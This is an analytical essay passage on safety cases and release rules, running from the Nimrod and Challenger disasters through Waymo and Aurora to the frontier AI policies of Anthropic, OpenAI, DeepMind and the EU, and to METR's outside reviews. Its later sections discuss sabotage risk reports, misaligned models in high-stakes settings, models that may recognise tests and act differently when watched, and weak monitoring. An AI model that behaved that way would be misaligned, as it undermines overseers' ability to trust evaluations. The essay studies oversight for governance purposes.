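Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, that someone would have dealt with them, and that XV230 would not have been lost. BAE first responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and Haddon-Cave ranks three possible sources of fuel, with an overflow during refuelling the most likely. But in all three the fuel meets the same hot pipe, so this uncertainty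 does little to excuse a safety case that left the pipe unassessed.

It is harder to be sure that someone would have acted on a proper warning, because the ministry was trying to cut costs by 20% over five years and the Nimrod's replacement was late.

### Which parts of the rule failed

A closure rule needs a default for when the safety case is unfinished, and for the Nimrod the default was to keep flying. XV230 had entered service in 1969, and the fleet flew throughout the four years it took to write the safety case. It would have kept flying even if nobody had ever finished the case. A developer can withhold a new AI model until its safety case is finished, but a developer who writes the case after release is in the same position as the ministry, because the model is already in use.

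The aircraft was assumed to be "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling only in about 1989, and the RAF started using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. Much of the clean record therefore came from aircraft that lacked the most probable source of the fuel. Tests of an AI system have the same problem when the test requests don't resemble real use.

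The ministry did have rules, but the project team didn't follow its own safety management plan and never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who was supposed to audit the case. An open hazard should have blocked the signature but didn't.

There were several signatures, but they added little assurance. An adviser's signature is no evidence of safety if the adviser will sign whatever the reports contain. It may even do harm, because the other signatories will think that somebody has checked. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes a ministry with so many safety committees that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

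The approval also didn't lapse when new evidence arrived. In November 2004, the same kind of hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was still unfinished, so the engineers could have reopened H73 without admitting they had approved anything wrongly.

Despite all this, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, nobody had been involved in writing the safety case and very few people knew it existed. He also passed on advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York. They advised that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe",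 and should point out where more work is needed.

The ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010, but it is hard to tell how much this improved safety. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that a routine inspection in 2016 found serious wiring problems in the RAF's six Sentry radar aircraft, which effectively grounded the fleet. Aerossurance questions how much had changed since 2006. The faults are discouraging, but grounding the fleet is what an organisation should do if its default is not to fly. In NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published for the twentieth anniversary, the ministry's equipment organisation describes independent scrutiny as part of its daily work. Its director of engineering also mentions "significant resource challenges", which were among the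 causes Haddon-Cave identified.

### The night before Challenger

An organisation that normally requires evidence that a launch is safe can reverse that default in an evening. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, and on earlier flights the rubber seals in the boosters had never been colder than 53. NASA managers disputed the advice, and one said he was "appalled" by it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had no data to quantify his concern. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection. He testified that in earlier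 reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it couldn't. Challenger broke up after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He was arguing against a delay on the grounds that rules should be fixed in advance, but the reasons for fixing rules in advance don't justify ignoring a newly discovered danger. A closure rule should therefore be hard to relax at the last minute but easy to tighten.

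### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready. The industry defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2025) says that driverless car companies have not agreed on how to decide when a system is ready.

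The criteria combine several kinds of evidence that safety engineers and statisticians tend to argue for separately. Engineers look for hazards in the car's design, behaviour and operation, then check that the car meets the requirements they wrote in response. Others assess how easily an attacker could break into the system. Waymo compares the system with a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulated conflicts that other road users start. It also uses real and simulated collisions to predict how many collisions of each severity will occur per million miles, and compares this with a rate for human drivers.

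One criterion covers cars that stop or slow down when they shouldn't. When a car's software can't determine what to do, stopping near fast traffic may cause a collision. Failing to act can also be harmful, so the safe default depends on the setting.

Another criterion addresses the problem of dangers that nobody has listed. Waymo tracks how often it discovers new kinds of situation that could cause serious injury. Its judgement here is qualitative, but a formula by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good shows why the rate of discovery is informative. If engineers have recorded $N$ dangerous encounters, and $n_1$ of them are of a kind that has occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly

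$$\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

With 5,000 encounters and ten such kinds, the chance is about 0.2%. This estimates how incomplete the list is, which a safety engineer can't tell from the list alone. However, it assumes the next encounter comes from the same sort of driving as the others, and a rare kind of encounter could still be disastrous.

Waymo's reviewers consider the criteria as a set and judge the overall risk because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine risks from so many sources into a single number. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks after a more precise discussion of what to measure. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo looks at, but not what result would block a release or whether a strong result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another.

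Waymo uses the safety case in an unusual way, to argue that its approval procedure, if followed consistently, will let through only acceptably safe releases. The procedure then approves or rejects each version. This is a sensible way to justify a closure rule, because engineers have to defend the rule itself with evidence. The safety case is still only as good as the company's discipline in following the procedure, and the Nimrod team lacked that discipline.

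Waymo decides on each release itself, at an internal readiness review. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles separately decides where the cars may operate without a driver. A Waymo filing with the state's utilities commission includes the department's approval letter of 21 November 2025 and a map of the approved area.

### What Aurora closed

Aurora, which makes driving systems for lorries, began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It announced that it had first "closed" its safety case, meaning that it had gathered the evidence it considered sufficient for every claim in the case that applied to this route and these operating conditions. Favarò and colleagues cite the published framework for the case, which is a tree of claims under the top claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The main supporting claims are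 that the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, resists misuse and comes from a trustworthy organisation.

This is a closure rule, and a stricter one than the Nimrod team followed, because the lorries could not run without a driver while a claim was unsupported. However, Aurora itself decided what evidence was sufficient, and the public can read the framework but not most of the evidence. The closure also covered only a narrow use, so Aurora had to do more validation to drive at night.

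Within weeks of the launch, the lorry manufacturer PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its testing showed the observer wasn't needed for safety. The disagreement shows that a company can close its safety case without satisfying another company affected by the consequences, though it doesn't show that the case was wrong.

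### Crash rates after approval

Driverless taxis have driven enough miles to allow a comparison between the approved system and the alternative, which was not possible for Nimrod or Challenger. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo made this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They counted crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025, and compared them with crashes by human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places.

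Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, caused a suspected serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those that caused an injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more frequent, although there may have been too few crashes of the rarer types to tell.

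The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data, but the crash data come from reports that federal rules require. The result is strong evidence that the system was better than human drivers at avoiding injuries where it drove.

It is much weaker evidence about deaths. The US averages about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 per 56.7 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have no deaths over 56.7 million miles about half the time. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below average.

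Injury figures also miss failures that hurt nobody. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported around twenty cases, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had approved the software even though its criteria already included compliance with the rules of the road. Earlier that year, it had recalled software in about 1,200 cars because the cars could run into gates and chains. In both cases it could correct the whole fleet by updating the software.

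Even very good crash figures leave it unclear how much the sign-off contributed, because Waymo may build good systems that would have passed any procedure. To find out, we would need to know how many releases the criteria had blocked and whether those releases were worse. Waymo is also the company that succeeded. Uber and Cruise, both mentioned in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), had also decided that their cars were fit for public roads. Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise's taxi service in San Francisco was suspended in 2023 after a series of pedestrian injuries.

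### What carries over to AI models

A driverless taxi may operate only in a mapped area, and Waymo's reviewers consider the vehicle, the place and the number of cars. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier AI examine a model's dangerous capabilities apart from any specific setting. A developer can narrow the setting by releasing a chat model only to hospital pharmacists, for example. The safety case would then be easier to make, but it would not cover a release to the public.

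Driverless vehicles can also be compared with human drivers. Everyone agrees that a crash is a harm, police and insurers record crashes, and human drivers cause them at a known rate. If a chat model gives someone useful help with a weapon, however, the developer may never find out, and there is no accepted human rate of giving such help for the model to beat.

Driverless vehicles and AI models can both be released gradually. An AI developer can start with a few customers and expand if nothing goes wrong, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them as Waymo recalls software. A small release also reveals only failures common enough to occur during it. With fifty customers, a developer may quickly learn that its model invents drug doses, but it won't learn whether the model would help someone start an epidemic, because almost certainly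 none of those customers will be trying to.

The biggest difference between driverless vehicles and AI models is how fast evidence accumulates. A thousand taxis collect a thousand car-years of experience in a year, and most of their crashes are separate events. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, and a global catastrophe would affect all their users at once. Showing from experience alone that the risk of such a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 per year would take about 3,000 years without one, by the rule of three. Running more copies wouldn't shorten that time, because the limit applies to the whole deployment.

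An AI developer could still borrow Waymo's practice of predicting how a release will perform and then checking the prediction. Before releasing the chat model, the developer could predict how often it will give harmful medical advice, how often users will find new jailbreaks, and how many harmful answers its filters will miss, then compare these figures with a sample of real use. If the predictions were repeatedly too optimistic, nobody should trust the team's estimate of a rarer danger. Accurate predictions would be some reason to trust the team's methods, although a team that predicts bad medical advice well could still be wrong about biological weapons.

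## How binding AI developers' deployment rules are

Waymo and Aurora judge their own safety cases, and so do the companies that develop frontier AI models. But the largest frontier AI developers have published rules for what they must do before they release a dangerous model. Most are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model gains a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards before going further. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

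A rule like this binds a developer only if it can stop a release the developer would otherwise make. That depends on what the developer has to show, what happens if it can't, and whether it can change the rule when the rule becomes inconvenient.

### Three developers and the European code

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, lists dangerous capabilities and the argument a developer should be able to make about each. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry. It expects to meet some of them but doesn't promise to follow them if others don't.

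OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model must also have such safeguards during development. An internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

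The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, DeepMind writes a safety case, and the model can go on general release only after an internal governance body judges the case adequate.

All three companies have also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. For each risk the code calls systemic, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a margin for error.

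| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show? | A strong argument that catastrophe is not significantly more likely | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | An adequate safety case for each critical level reached | Each systemic risk is acceptable |
| Is the pass mark fixed beforehand? | Capability thresholds, mostly in words | Capability thresholds in words | Capability levels in words | Measurable tiers, which the developer chooses |
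| What if it can't show this? | Delay only in certain competitive situations | No deployment, with an exception for competitors' conduct | No general release | No release, or restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or deputy; a board committee can reverse | Internal governance body | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
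| Who can change the rule? | Board | Company leadership | Google | The developer changes its own tiers and tells the AI Office |

None of these documents sets a test score that would block a release. Suppose the chat model gives one harmful answer in 915 weapons requests. The developer would have to hold the model back under the example closure rule, which allows no harmful answers, but under any of the four rules in the table, somebody would have to judge whether the remaining safeguards were sufficient, adequate or strong.

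OpenAI's exception lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how such a rule develops. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

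The first version also prescribed some of the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Any fixed pass mark faces this difficulty, because a test written for last year's models may not suit newer ones. But the change left more to the company's judgement.

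That month, Anthropic also reported where it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its disclosure of a three-day delay suggests that it takes its rule fairly seriously. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

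Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) let the company keep its ordinary safeguards for a new model only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. To show this, the company had to argue that it hadn't overlooked a threat carrying substantial risk, test the model without the safety training that might hide an ability, and forecast how later improvements might raise the test results. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

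Anthropic would then need stronger safeguards, and if it couldn't show that these were good enough, it would restrict the model. In the worst case, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the weights. As in Mayo's reasoning, this default requires the developer to refute the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. However, Anthropic didn't specify how many hours its red team had to spend or what result would count as a failure.

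Version 2.2 made only one change, to Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against theft. The company no longer had to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have lasting access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to get help with weapons by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one, and that few employees could steal one. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. An outsider couldn't tell whether the company had corrected a mistake in its standard or lowered the standard to one it could meet.

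### Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold

One threshold in version 2.2, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it judged that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

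In a similar report the year before, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and described the exercise as practice for obligations that the policy might impose later.

The decision that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold probably made little difference to what readers learned, because the sabotage report covered much of the same ground as an affirmative case. It made more difference to what Anthropic would have to do if the argument was bad. Version 2.2 required the affirmative case as one of its safeguards, so if Anthropic had needed one and couldn't make it, it would have had to restrict the model, whereas a poor voluntary report didn't oblige it to do so.

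The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. The outcome therefore depended on whether ruling this out, described as "increasingly difficult", had become too difficult. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made that judgement two weeks before Anthropic replaced it.

### Arguments instead of safety levels

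Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. The policy no longer ties each future capability level to a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make, with the aim of "making a strong case for safety".

Part of Anthropic's reasoning was that the old thresholds and lists had proved hard to use. Opus 4.6 had come close to a threshold, and nobody could say confidently which side it was on. Anthropic also found a specific list of controls too rigid for models that nobody had built yet. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed list, but "a strong case" is vaguer. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

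The other reason was competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

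The company still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

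In a close race between developers of mixed quality, neither condition holds. The second condition also wouldn't lead developers to start being cautious, because if every developer adopted it, they would all comply whether all of them were careful or none were. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and that it remains free to do so.

In exchange, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, whether or not they have crossed a threshold. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's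 directors.

### Whether a rule that its author can rewrite is binding

Critics reply that a rule doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it when a model comes close to triggering it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists Anthropic's abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop among reasons to doubt the company's caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Calvin's list and the response by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

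Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and said that Anthropic had often accepted commercial losses for safety. His examples included delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biological requests very strictly. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier of AI development.

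These examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself. Another example, from Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But a company can do all this without a binding rule. Outsiders can use a rule to predict what the company will do when its interests differ from theirs, and past restraint is only a rough guide to that.

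The argument about competitors also applied when Anthropic made its promise in 2023, because a unilateral pause would have let competitors get ahead then too. The difference by 2026 was that keeping the promise might soon be expensive. Anthropic may still have been right to drop it if a pause by one company would make a catastrophe more likely. In that case, it should probably not have made the promise without conditions, and other developers are likely to revise their unconditional promises in similar ways.

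The procedure for changing the policy gives outsiders little protection. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic made four further revisions between April and July 2026, not all of which weakened the policy. One in April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

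Laws can turn a voluntary policy into a partly binding one. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may still change the framework, but must publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. Anthropic meets such requirements through separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Calvin says the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

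### A threshold at a factor of two

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on small changes to a rule. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if AI capabilities are improving at double the usual rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If developers would normally increase effective computing power ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means making two years' worth of gains in one year, an 81-fold increase.

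On 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified what counts as doubling. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools have restored it to the old pace, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate could continue unchanged.

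The company's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July, one week later. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a true figure above two "seems plausible". METR, an outside evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

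No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome depends on what the rules assume by default. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. Under version 3.4, a model is over this threshold only if Anthropic determines that it is. A plausible estimate above two would have been a serious problem under the first rule, but has no automatic effect under the second. Robert Lund described a similar reversal in which his company, the night before the Challenger launch, had to prove that the shuttle wasn't ready.

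METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had reached that conclusion itself, it would have had to obtain a full outside review of any report with important redactions, and the two commitments to delay would have become relevant, but it wouldn't have had to stop.

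### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The policy doesn't tie either rating to any action.

The argument for the rating is structured like a safety case, with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe is complete enough.

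The third claim is that undetected, severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour, a study of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these decisive. Its conclusions from each one alone range from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" only by combining them.

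This combination is sound if the four lines of evidence are independent, but they may not be. If Anthropic's models recognise tests, both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic says in the report's list of limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. On Mayo's account, a rating from such methods has little support.

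So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but relied on much less of the argument. The part they relied on is close to an inability argument, like DeepMind's case that its model couldn't scheme. This kind of argument gets weaker as models become more capable. If the next generation can act covertly, Anthropic will need the parts of the argument that the reviewers found inadequate.

### What METR's earlier reviews changed

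METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and other unpublished evidence, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but it wanted more analysis in places. METR could also compare the report with its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

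A more critical review in May 2026 found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). METR then wrote an updated review of changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In both cases, the review process gave Anthropic a chance to repair its argument. But unlike an open doubt in Assurance 2.0, METR's criticisms didn't block anything, and Anthropic's models stayed in use while the criticisms were unresolved.

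METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Comparing companies in this way could eventually help with the weakness in Anthropic's competitor clauses, because a company can match its competitors' safeguards only if it knows what they are.

The terms of access have varied. For the misalignment review in October, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. However, the unpublished report contained examples that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

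Access then improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also no longer had a veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, since a public account of how to accelerate AI research might increase the risk. But METR also says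 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives readers more reason to want to see it.

### Review without the power to stop a release

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to take it on trust, just as they do the company's claims.

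Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He adds that METR is too close to the people it reviews, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a building that hosts staff from some AI laboratories, and Anthropic credits METR with introducing the kind of policy whose results METR now assesses.

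Anthropic's rules address part of this complaint. Nobody who works on a formal review under its policy may have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. METR's published criticisms also suggest that it doesn't merely approve what it receives, unlike the adviser who signed the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. But Gyges is right that METR has no authority, even if it is candid.

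Even a formal review under the policy comes too late to affect the initial sign-off. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within the following week and have 30 days to comment. Risk reports follow their own schedule rather than accompanying each new model, so the models they cover are usually already in use. METR published its verdict on the misalignment section of the August report 97 days after the date to which the report applied. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may require this later.

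The Long-Term Benefit Trust could narrow the gap, since it can now demand an outside review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report. The policy also has a third party check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That check covers whether the company wrote the report and showed it to the right people, not whether the model was safe enough to release.

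European law includes the power to stop a release. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike METR, the Commission doesn't need the developer's permission. But companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and under the code the Commission would start from risk tiers that the developer had chosen. It would first have to decide whether those tiers were strict enough.
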